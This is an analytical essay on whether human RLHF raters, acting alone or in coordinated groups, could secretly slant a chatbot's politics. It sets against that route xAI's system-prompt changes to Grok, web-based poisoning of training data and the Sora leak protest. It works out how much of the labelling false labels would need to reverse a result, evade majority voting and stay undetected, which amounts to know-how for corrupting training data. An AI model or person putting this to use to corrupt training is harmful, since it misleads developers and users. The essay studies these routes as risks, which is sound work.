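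The Spec sometimes explicitly allows more than one answer. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI accepts either a reply that it has no opinion but can present several perspectives, or a short summary of each side's case. A rater comparing those two could pick either, but her choice would do little for a cause because neither answer argues for one side. With labels she can defend, she can affect the order, length and tone of the arguments, but she can't easily produce a chatbot that promotes her side. To do that, she would have to mark plainly one-sided answers as better, and most honest raters would choose the other answer in those comparisons.

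OpenAI does not expect to close these gaps completely. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case, and says that models often face questions with no moral answer that everyone would accept. For these grey areas, OpenAI provides lists of considerations and a few examples from near the borderline. It also leaves some internal policy distinctions out of the public document, so its raters may have more detailed instructions than outsiders can see.

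A rater might have more influence by openly trying to change the rules than by misreporting. At the weekly meetings that OpenAI described in 2023, she could have argued for her own reading of an unclear instruction, and if staff had adopted it, every other rater would have had to follow it. But many other people influence the rules too, including the dozens of OpenAI employees who have contributed text to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) also reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and made some changes where they did not.

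### When raters lean the same way

The strongest objection to this view is that raters may not be independent. Eckman and colleagues assume that raters' effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the effects cancel out. If many raters lean in the same direction, adding more of them does not cancel their shared bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk examine this problem, although they are concerned with stress and not politics. They suggest that raters who work under sustained strain, for example after reading a lot of distressing material, may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They expect readers to object that the sheer scale of RLHF would dilute the effect, and reply with a simple model. If a fraction f of the labels comes from affected raters, and strain makes those raters more likely to choose a certain kind of answer by an amount δ, the overall preference shifts by:

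f × δ

The total number of raters does not appear in this formula. If 20% of the labels come from affected raters, and those raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall shift is three points, whether the company has a thousand labels or a million. On an evenly divided question, a three-point shift produces a score gap of 0.12.

By the same formula, a lone misreporter matters less as a project grows. In the abortion example, she supplies 1% of the labels and is 60 points less likely to choose A than an honest rater, which shifts the total by 0.6 points. To keep that effect, she would have to label ten times as much whenever the dataset grew tenfold, and she would soon run out of time. A group that makes up a fixed share of the workforce can keep its effect because its output grows with the project.

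A mild, sincere lean shared by many raters can therefore change the result more than one rater's deliberate lying. If half of the raters were ten points less likely to choose the balanced answer because of their convictions, its support would fall from 60% to 55% and the gap from 0.41 to 0.20. That fall in support is about eight times what the misreporter achieved. She would then need only 9% of the labels to reverse the result.

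Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate this kind of shift from correlation between raters, which in their model leaves the average shift unchanged but makes the result less reliable. Raters often work in teams for the same outside firm, in the same region and under similar conditions. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the Kish design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in a team, and ρ measures how alike a team's members are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With teams of 200 and ρ of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who each give one label provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. On an evenly divided question, the typical chance error would grow from 1.6 percentage points to about 7. This workforce has five teams, so hiring one team instead of another could change the result more than a single liar could.

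All of these numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show only that dilution can fail. They propose an audit and a pilot study but report no results from either, and they note that nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF raters. They also concede that most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference comparisons.

Recruits with similar politics would have the same effect without coordinating. Twenty raters who each supply 1% of the labels and always mark B would together supply the 20% that reversed the gap in the earlier example. Majority voting would not stop them. With a fifth of the votes, two or more of them would land on about one three-rater panel in ten and outvote any honest colleague. The balanced answer would get 48% of the individual votes but win only 47% of the panels, so voting would slightly increase their advantage.

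There is some evidence that politics affects labels. Eckman and colleagues cite research that found conservative labellers were less likely to flag anti-Black language. They also explain why a workforce might lean one way. The traits that lead people to take up labelling may also affect how they label, and people with strong views may choose tasks on subjects they care about. In their example, someone who worries about bicycle safety may be keener to label photographs of possible bike-lane violations and quicker to see violations in them. They expect this based on experience with surveys and do not measure it among AI raters.

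They discuss two remedies. One is to recruit a more varied group of raters, which may be difficult because many people have no interest in the work. The other is to give extra weight to labels from under-represented groups, as pollsters do. That would correct a shared lean but undo some of the dilution. Suppose five of a company's 100 raters are conservative, and their labels are weighted to count for 40% of the total. Each of the five then has 8% of the influence instead of 1%. If one of them always marked B, the gap on the 60–40 question would fall to 0.21 instead of 0.38. Weighting also requires the company to know its raters' politics, usually by asking them. Eckman and colleagues note that some crowdworkers already give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy, and a rater who was mislabeling for ideological reasons would have a further reason to lie.

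## The view that the company, not the rater, sets a model's politics

A company that gives some raters' labels extra weight is deciding how much each political group will shape its model. It makes many other decisions like this, and on a third view they determine the model's politics. The company picks the text that the model learns from, hires the raters, writes their guidelines and tells the finished chatbot how to answer. The raters' honest convictions then add their own lean. People who hold this view can accept that a rater might lie for a cause, but they think she would add little to the lean that her employer and her sincere colleagues have already given the model.

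### Where a company can set the lean

Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* describes four ways developers shape a chatbot's values. They choose the model's initial training data. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 up to six times more on Wikipedia than on other datasets because it thought Wikipedia was better material. Developers also write manuals setting out their preferred ethical stances, which human raters or AI judges use to score answers. They write a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. Finally, they can add filters that block whole subjects.

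A rater takes part in only one of these, and there she follows the company's manual. Suppose again that honest raters prefer the balanced answer on abortion 60% of the time. The company can move the score gap from 0.41 to -0.41 just by rewriting its guidelines so that only 40% of their labels favour that answer. A rater who secretly objects would need to supply a sixth of all the labels to bring the gap back to zero.

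A rater who likes the new guidelines has no reason to lie, because her honest labels already advance her politics. Misreporting therefore appeals mainly to raters whose politics differ from the company's, and they have the most colleagues whose labels counteract theirs.

### What xAI told its tutors

The best-known example of political guidelines comes from xAI. In February 2025, Business Insider reported that the company had instructed its tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to the onboarding documents, Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias but, as Snoswell notes, it should also avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

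These last two instructions are in tension, and much depends on who decides which debates have only one good side. The documents included set answers for some cases. On whether people can be racist towards white people, the right answer was "a hard yes", according to The Pratt Perspective's *Grok AI*, a newsletter's summary of the report. It also says that the documents listed racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism as "social phobias" that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, and that an answer in favour of diversity could count as a violation. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had to challenge Grok's answers on feminism and socialism.

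A tutor who marked down an answer that favoured diversity was therefore doing what xAI asked, even if she was glad to do it. She would have been misreporting if she had marked it up because she disagreed with the policy. In Coyne's terms, xAI was using its tutors as an extension of its designers.

The evidence above comes from documents, but the accounts of how the work felt come from anonymous workers. Four had the impression that the training prioritized right-wing views, and one said the general idea seemed to be to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". One also believed that xAI's training of new tutors filtered out people with left-leaning views. Another saw nothing unusual and described the work as normal.

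The belief about filtering would matter most if it were true, because choosing the whole workforce by its politics would shift far more labels than one dishonest rater could. But a tutor can see who leaves without knowing why, and one person's belief is weak evidence of a policy. OpenAI turned down applicants who often disagreed with its researchers, which is a better-documented case of selection, although it tested agreement on labels rather than party loyalty.

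It is also unclear how much the instructions achieved. In the same month, Grok told some users that Musk "spreads lies", and said that both he and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). *Grok Grok*, a LessWrong post, described the chatbot as rather woke and extremely hostile to both men. If a team with written instructions could not make Grok conservative, one secret activist would probably have had even less success. However, the instructions may have been too recent to affect the model, or Grok might have leaned further left without them.

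When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained of "woke" answers from Grok, Musk blamed its training data, replying that the internet, on which xAI had trained it, was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. In June 2025 he asked users of his social network X for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions. Snoswell says that outsiders don't know whether xAI used any of them. Anyone with a cause could answer Musk's request without being hired, reading guidelines or pretending to be neutral.

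### Changing the answers without retraining

A company can change a chatbot's answers faster through the system prompt than through new data or new labels. The chatbot generates each word from all the text in its context window, including the developer's instructions, so a new line in the prompt can change answers on every subject at once, for every user. The company can remove the line the same day.

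Musk often promised such corrections in public. In one example from the American public radio station WUSF (2025), a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

The New York Times tested how far such changes had moved Grok overall, as The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, through its programming interface. They repeated this with the successive system prompts that xAI had used, in effect recreating older versions of the chatbot.

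Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under its prompt of 16 May 2025, it declined to answer without neutral statistics. Under its prompt of 6 July, which included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Between the two prompts, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said right-wing violence tended to be more deadly.

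By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). That is at least 21 questions to the right and about 14 to the left. The reporters also tried a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without the added prompt, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

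The best evidence that the company sets a model's politics is that Grok's answers changed when reporters changed the prompt, without any new labels from tutors. The public Grok's tilt on economic questions therefore came largely from a few sentences that xAI wrote.

The test also shows that xAI had more power over Grok's politics than anyone else but could not control them precisely. Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot, but its answers on abortion moved left. The instructions to be politically incorrect also preceded the worst episode of that summer, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek reports that xAI took Grok offline for a time. Musk said the episode happened because Grok was too eager to please its users.

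The company, or whoever writes the web pages a model retrieves, can also influence the model's politics through search results. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 test on nearly 500 American election races, Grok recommended the Republican in 92%, but refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access.

### Two changes that xAI blamed on its staff

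Twice in 2025, xAI said that someone inside the company had changed Grok's prompt without permission. In February, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation found that its prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump did. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

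In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Czopek reports that the company then promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

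These are the closest known cases to a lone insider changing a chatbot's politics, but they did not involve raters or labels. The evidence also comes from xAI, and a company in trouble has an obvious reason to blame one employee. Babuschkin said the employee behind the February change thought it would help, and the instruction protected xAI's owner, so even by xAI's own account it was not an act of resistance. The company's statement about the May change did not name a person or a motive.

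The incidents show that an insider can do much more by changing the prompt than a rater can by mislabeling. The insider's change reaches every user at once, undiluted by anyone else's. But it is also easy to find. Users exposed the February instruction by getting Grok to show it to them, and the May one was noticed when it turned up in conversations about baseball. A false label adds no text that users could find, and its effect is mixed with those of thousands of honest labels. An activist who could choose would want access to the prompt if speed mattered, but might prefer labeling if she wanted to stay hidden. Far more people can get access to labeling, particularly if xAI kept its promise to review prompt changes.

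### Raters who mean what they mark

A workforce can also give a model a political lean without anyone intending it. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's politics affect their judgment of political statements. They tested 2,000 people in the Netherlands in May 2022 and 2,000 in the United States in January 2023. They registered their plan for the Dutch experiment in advance, which makes it harder to fit the hypotheses to the results, but did not register the American experiment, which was a close replication.

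Participants read statements by political parties and marked each party's position as in favour, against or no stance. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw the party's name or only "X", and whether the statement was clear or vague. For example, a clear statement had Republicans saying that immigration should be made more difficult, while a vague one had them saying that many immigrants are crossing the border. The researchers then measured how far each person stood from the party on a left-right scale from 0 to 10.

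Distance from the party made almost no difference overall. Each step on the scale changed the chance of a correct label by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, so even ten steps, the widest possible distance, would change it by only two points. On clear sentences, nearly everyone gave the answer the researchers considered right.

Politics mattered somewhat more on the vague sentences, but its effect was inconsistent. In the Netherlands, people far from the party were about ten points more accurate than those close to it when the researchers accepted only "no stance" as correct. In the United States, under a looser standard that also accepted an inferred position, people far from the party were about five points less accurate. Van der Velden and colleagues call this evidence mixed. Hiding the party's name did not reduce the effect of ideology, although in an exploratory analysis it made people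 about 15 points more accurate on vague sentences.

The participants had no model to steer, so these differences measure sincere bias (and political knowledge), not misreporting. Their results suggest that honest raters with opposed politics will agree on most clear cases. Comparing two fairly balanced answers on abortion is more like interpreting the vague sentences. The rater must also judge which answer is fairer, not just what a party meant, and her convictions might affect that judgment more.

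The American figure is half the ten-point lean in the earlier abortion example. If half of the raters leaned by this smaller amount, they would still shift the result about four times as far as the misreporter who supplied 1% of the labels.

Other research finds clearer differences between political groups. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), an article in The Journal of Politics, reports that labels for a set of American images and a set of Dutch texts differed significantly by labelers' gender and political identity on a range of tasks. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be small. The result is compatible with the near-zero average in the Dutch experiment, because political identity could matter for some kinds of material and not for others.

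Whether such differences cancel out depends on whom the company hires. van der Velden and colleagues cite earlier studies in which crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, were younger and more liberal than the general public. They warn that a politically skewed team could produce a biased standard for everyone else's labels. The article in The Journal of Politics discusses adjusting labels according to who gave them, weighting them to match a target population, or modelling each group separately. Only the company can make these adjustments, so it partly controls the effect of even sincere bias.

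### Whom the critics blame

Public complaints about biased chatbots are common, but few concern raters. The most prominent one that does came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the bias he was most nervous about was that of the human feedback raters. He then discussed how to select them and get a representative sample, which he described as the part OpenAI understood least well. He was worried about a skewed workforce and did not suggest that raters were lying.

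*Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, an article in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, similarly reports that the Post tested chatbots in June 2026 and noted that the workers who fine-tune them can add bias. This also describes a skew, and the article does not say whether the workers know they are adding it.

Critics of "woke AI" more often allege intent, but they accuse the people in charge. In December 2022 Musk wrote that "the danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly" (Fortune, 2023). The lie he means is the chatbot's answer, and a rater who followed a company's instructions to produce it would be reporting faithfully. PJ Media's *The Rise of Woke AI* (2026), a conservative columnist's advice on choosing a chatbot, says that a chatbot's lean will reflect its owners and developers, and that designers, programmers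 and overseers make sure it does what they want. *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias* (Molloy, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said in December 2026 that the people building AI would push their politics into its answers. Molloy replies that Musk, whom Vance seemed to exempt, is the one who has been caught doing it.

Companies also make this charge against each other. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News in 2026 that "the woke mind virus" had "lobotomized" every other major model. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reports that OpenAI replied by pointing to its Model Spec and saying that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any detectable political bias. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims.

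Several of these people allege that the instructions are biased and the staff follow them. None accuses a paid rater of marking answers against her instructions. If the allegation is right, better checks on raters would wrongly flag those who refused to apply the biased rules as unreliable.

### Why the rater's route stays open

This evidence shows that a model's politics can be shaped in other ways, but it does not rule out influence from raters. A company can shift its chatbot's politics through the prompt while a rater shifts those of the underlying model. The two effects can add up, even if one is larger.

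The company's influence and the rater's can also interact. A lone misreporter needs far fewer false labels to change the result when honest raters are almost evenly divided, so a company whose guidelines lean towards her cause makes her lies more effective but gives her less reason to tell them. Guidelines that lean the other way have the opposite effects.

xAI told its tutors what to look for, and in January 2026 it was still advertising for people who could spot "subtle ideological capture" in Grok's answers. This suggests that the company expected labels to affect Grok's politics when many tutors gave them under common instructions, but it isn't evidence of what a single tutor could do.

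The prompt's limits also leave an activist rater some room to influence the model. In the Times test, the prompt failed to move the answers on abortion in the direction Musk wanted, so something in the trained model was counteracting or redirecting it. That could have been the raters' labels or the text the model was first trained on. Businesses that use the version without the added prompt get the trained model's lean more directly. An activist who cared about abortion would therefore be working on one of the subjects where the prompt, the company's quickest tool, worked worst.

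The Times reporters changed the prompt, so their test provides little evidence about labels. In van der Velden and colleagues' experiments, people labelled sentences, but nobody trained a chatbot on those labels. To find out how much one rater could change a model's politics, researchers would have to keep the prompt and the honest labels fixed, add false labels and retrain the model.

A company's open partisanship may also give raters a motive to misreport. A tutor who believed she was training the MAGA version of ChatGPT, and hated the idea, would have a stronger reason to do so than one whose employer asked for balance.

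## Do people with a cause seek this work, and can they get it?

Anger at a company's politics affects its ratings only if people who feel it take rating jobs and act on it. As of early November 2026, no news report, court case or company statement appears to describe a rater or red-teamer who has done this for a political cause, and no worker appears to have publicly admitted it.

One contractor has admitted to something close to ideological misreporting. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a person who had worked on models for several AI companies and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this made much difference,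 since hundreds of others were also rating, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

The labels in this account are deliberately false, but they don't push a model towards any party, so the contractor is sabotaging the work rather than serving a political cause. The evidence is also one anonymous person's word, and someone who clicks at random may prefer to call it resistance. If the account is true, though, a person hostile to AI got rating work from more than one company and kept labelling falsely, despite expecting hundreds of others to dilute the false labels. A partisan would need the same access and willingness to lie.

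### How much the silence counts

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because almost everyone involved has a reason to keep quiet. An AI company gains nothing by announcing that an activist slanted its data. Cox's sources spoke anonymously because their employers did not permit them to talk to the press. If a successful misreporter described what she had done, the company could delete her labels.

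Other rule-breaking by raters is apparently widespread, though few cases become public. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises interviews in New Scientist in which people paid to train models admitted using chatbots to do the work, although their employers forbade it. One of them thought only the most careless got caught.

A simple calculation shows what silence can and cannot rule out. Suppose each real case has a probability q of becoming public, independently of the others. The probability that N cases all stay hidden is then:

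(1 − q)^N

If each case has a 1% chance of becoming public (q = 1%), the chance that all of them stay hidden is about 90% for ten cases, 37% for a hundred and 5% for three hundred. The lack of public cases would then be good evidence against several hundred cases, but almost no evidence against ten. If q were 0.1%, even a few thousand cases could stay hidden. Nobody knows q. The cases would also not be independent if activists organised, because one member who talked could expose the whole group. The lack of public cases is therefore stronger evidence against organised campaigns than against lone raters.

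### From application to first task

Companies that supply raters actively recruit them. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, found dozens of recent job postings from the training-data firms Appen, Data Annotation and Scale AI that listed journalists as preferred candidates. Journalists are educated and write well, and some of them have strong political views.

The fullest account of getting this work comes from an anonymous writer in The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025). A recruiter for a large annotation company messaged the writer on LinkedIn in early 2024. The writer submitted a CV, verified an identity document, watched an introductory video, read long guides on how to rate answers for accuracy, writing style and safety, and then took an online assessment. The process took seven or eight hours, and the company paid $350 for it.

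None of these steps would have exposed a partisan. Identity checks, and the background checks some firms add, don't show what an applicant intends to do. The assessment tests whether she can apply the guides, and someone planning to misreport has good reason to apply them carefully until she is hired. xAI may be an exception if, as one tutor suspected, it filtered out left-leaning recruits.

The writer in The Spinoff is also the clearest example of someone who sought the work because they opposed AI. The writer was horrified by generative AI and applied on a "know-your-enemy impulse", but the article describes no false labelling. A supervisor praised the quality of the writer's tasks and complained only about speed. The writer came to depend on the income and stayed for 18 months.

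People seem to take this job more often for money than for a cause. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Bisma Farooq, a freelance journalist in India who became an annotator because her other work did not cover her bills, and then had what she called an existential crisis about it. Someone who needs the income may dislike the product but still have a strong reason to follow the rating guidelines. An activist with other income would be freer to lie but would have less reason to put up with the work.

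### Whether her subject ever comes up

Once hired, a rater usually works on whatever the firm gives her. The Spinoff's writer joined a team of about 30 people whose first project was nonpolitical. They found public-domain images, such as graphs, puzzles and royal family trees, and wrote questions about them with ideal answers. After that, the firm moved the writer from project to project, and sometimes suspended a project within days of promising weeks of work. An activist in the same position could go months without seeing a prompt on abortion.

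Some projects would suit a partisan rater much better. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. For each conversation, the contractor summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques several possible answers. Contractors choose their tasks from a dashboard, but they see the user's prompt only after choosing. A partisan could therefore seek out her subject only if the dashboard hinted at it, or if she could hand tasks back without attracting attention.

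Project Lily's instructions might help a rater who wanted to misreport for ideological reasons. Under one guide, answers should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help, and be clear, natural and "appropriately warm". A rater who disliked an answer's politics could mark it down as cold, and a reviewer would find that hard to disprove.

Suppose one prompt in a hundred is about abortion, each task takes 20 minutes, and she works ten hours a week, which is typical for xAI's freelancers. She would complete 30 tasks a week and see an abortion prompt about once every three weeks, or two or three in two months. The answers to some of those might not differ politically. If she worked 40 hours a week for a year, she would see about 60 abortion prompts. Cox reports that some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, so thousands of other people would be labelling answers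 on the same subject in the largest projects.

Red-teamers avoid this problem because they choose their own subjects. Tutors hired for political work also avoid it, and one such job at xAI involved spotting ideological capture in Grok's answers. These jobs suit someone with a cause much better, but there are probably fewer of them, and applicants whose politics differ from the company's might have to hide their views in an interview as well as in a test.

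Even a rater who was given tasks on her subject would be unlikely to learn what her labels did, especially if she never knew whose product she was rating, as happened to the rater who wrote SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*. Some ratings may not train a model directly. Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work, in a statement reproduced on sociologist Antonio Casilli's blog (*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, casilli.fr, 2025). A misreporter on such a project might distort a measurement while believing she was changing a chatbot.

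If a chatbot's answers on abortion changed months after a rater misreported, she could not tell whether her labels, her colleagues' or a new system prompt had caused the change. That makes misreporting unrewarding for anyone who wants to see results. The uncertainty would matter less to someone who considers misreporting a duty, or who, like Cox's saboteur, enjoys resisting or finds it easier than doing the job properly.

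She would probably have enough time. The Spinoff's writer left voluntarily after a year and a half, and projects ending suddenly had been the greater threat to the writer's job. The writer's supervisor lost her position after two months, though as far as the team knew she had done nothing wrong.

### The Sora protest

The best-documented case of people with a cause acting against an AI company from inside a testing programme happened on 26 November 2024. OpenAI had given a group of artists early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. Some of them used that access to put a working version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the name "PR-Puppets". Anyone could type a prompt and get a video.

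Their open letter, reproduced in Elwes (2024), *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, addressed OpenAI as "corporate AI overlords". The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them early testers, red-teamers and creative partners but was really using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists. They said hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their films screened, they wrote, and OpenAI had to approve every video before anyone could share it. The artists said they were opening Sora so that everyone could try what about 300 of them had been offered. Fewer than twenty artists and collectives signed by name, alongside an unstated number of anonymous testers.

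OpenAI shut off access after about three hours. By then, users had made 217 videos, according to Elwes, one of the organisers. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the company paused access for its early users while it investigated. A spokesperson said that hundreds of artists had helped to set priorities for new features and safeguards, and that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. OpenAI also promised to keep supporting artists through grants and events. Testers did have to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), so the protest broke the programme's rules.

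The damage was small. Goldman notes that the artists had exposed a connection to Sora, not the model itself, and that OpenAI could close it. Two weeks later, OpenAI said the early-access programme had more than 300 users in over 60 countries, who had made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. The protest produced about one video for every 2,300 of those requests.

These testers had much of what a misreporter would need. OpenAI had invited them, and it changed the product because of what they told it. Besides its decision on watermarks, it concluded from the programme that artists needed more freedom on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT would allow. Yet nothing in the letter suggests that anyone gave false feedback. The organisers wanted people to know that OpenAI wasn't paying them, and false bug reports would not have made that public. They went public instead and lost their access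 as a result.

The artists wrote that they did not oppose AI as a tool, and that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had. A company that picks testers from its admirers may keep out its strongest opponents, but it cannot foresee grievances that testers develop during the programme.

We know about the protesters because they wrote a letter. We would not know about a tester who had quietly skewed her reports, so the letter doesn't show that aggrieved testers always protest openly. It is also uncertain whether the protesters were red-teamers. OpenAI describes its red-teamers in nine countries separately from its early-access artists, so it may never have considered the protesters red-teamers, whatever it told them when it invited them.

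Paid raters have also openly fought their employers. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, quoting WIRED, describes how raters employed by GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, tried to form a union. Two filed a complaint with the US National Labor Relations Board, saying that the company had fired them unfairly. Like the artists, they wanted their employer to change how it treated them, and secret false labels would not have helped with that.

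### Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook

Politically committed people put a lot of effort into other kinds of information work. In January 2025 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteer editors that rules on other editors' conduct, barred eight people from both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from editing about it. Some had worked on the subject unpaid for many years. The committee also created a penalty that limits an editor's work on the conflict to a third of her edits.

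The ruling is good evidence of motive but not of lying, because the committee judges how people edit rather than which side's account is right, and most of these editors probably believed what they wrote. Wikipedia also gives an activist advantages that rating lacks. She can choose the article, see her change at once, and argue for it if somebody reverses it. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, which let opponents collect evidence against the eight, whereas only the company can read the record of a rater's work.

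Editing Wikipedia is also a way to influence chatbots, since developers have trained heavily on it. An activist might influence a model more by doing this in her spare time than by labelling for a client she can't identify.

On 2 November 2017, his last day at work, a customer support contractor at Twitter deactivated Donald Trump's personal account, which stayed offline for 11 minutes. He later called it a mistake, though many people had assumed his motive was political. He said that a user had reported the account and that he had started to deactivate it without expecting the system to go through with it. If he was telling the truth, the case is not evidence about activists. Either way, it shows that a company can give a temporary worker far more power than it meant to.

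The contractor's action, like a change to a chatbot's prompt, took effect for millions of people at once, so Twitter noticed and reversed it almost immediately. A rater can't take any comparable action. The incident also suggests that a worker's last day is risky.

Facebook's moderators did work that looks more like rating. They often worked for outside firms, and they made many small judgments under a detailed rulebook. In June 2020 Project Veritas, a conservative group that makes hidden-camera videos, released recordings of moderators at one of those firms, Cognizant. In one, a moderator said she would delete anybody in a MAGA hat for terrorism.

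The recordings support only an allegation that moderators abused their position. Project Veritas had a political purpose, and critics had long accused it of misleading editing. The moderator may have been joking about a tedious job. Most importantly, her recorded remarks do not show that she deleted anything. Evidence of that would have to come from Facebook's logs.

A moderator who deliberately deletes a post that should have stayed up removes it without anybody else's vote, but the person who wrote it can notice and complain. Users never see a rater's false label, so nobody outside the company can complain about it. A partisan moderator therefore has more certain effects than a partisan rater and runs a greater risk of exposure.

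### Why not do it openly?

An activist has several easier ways to influence a chatbot than working as a rater. In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on reducing political bias in its AI. Unlike a rater, he did not have to pass a test or follow anyone's guidelines, and he could take public credit. It is unclear how many of the chatbot's answers changed as a result. His route required a real grievance, a lawyer and a large following, which most people with a cause don't have.

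Politicians have also pressured companies. An opinion article in The New Republic describes a July 2025 executive order in which Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". That month Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

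People who hold no office and have little money can write web pages instead. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on an article that falsely ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Point.md's *Политики в США научились менять информацию о себе у чат-ботов*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes a more honest approach by Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's legislature. He added questions and answers about himself to his campaign site, and chatbots began to use them.

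Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a site about the American elections of November 2026. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on voter guides from non-profit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. The chatbots cited the site in a large share of these answers, though a citation doesn't prove that an answer leaned Ezrick's way. He could check the site's progress by asking the chatbots.

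Opponents of AI itself have made the same choice. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes Poison Fountain as a project that urges website owners to link to corrupted pages, so that the programs that collect training data will pick them up. Red Hot Cyber reports that five people run it, some of whom work for major companies. They want to damage models, not give them a political lean. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* places them in a wider movement that includes artists who alter their images before posting them. These people plainly have the motive to spoil training data, and they can do it on the web without an application or a supervisor.

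Web pages can change the model itself, as labels do, as well as what a chatbot looks up. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes a study in Nature which found that media coordinated by the Chinese state appears in training data and can influence a model's answers. Chatbots were more favourable to China when people asked in Chinese than in English, and similar patterns appeared across 37 countries with different levels of media control. But one activist can publish far less than a government, so she might find it hard to change a model's training text by herself.

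Rating still has a few advantages for someone in her position. She doesn't need an audience or money, and the company pays her. Her labels concern how a chatbot weighs and words an argument, which is difficult to influence by publishing facts. Users can see that a chatbot has cited the Ballot Brief, and a developer can stop it from doing so, but nobody can tell from an answer which raters influenced it. The person most likely to choose rating is therefore patient and secretive, and doesn't need to know whether it worked.

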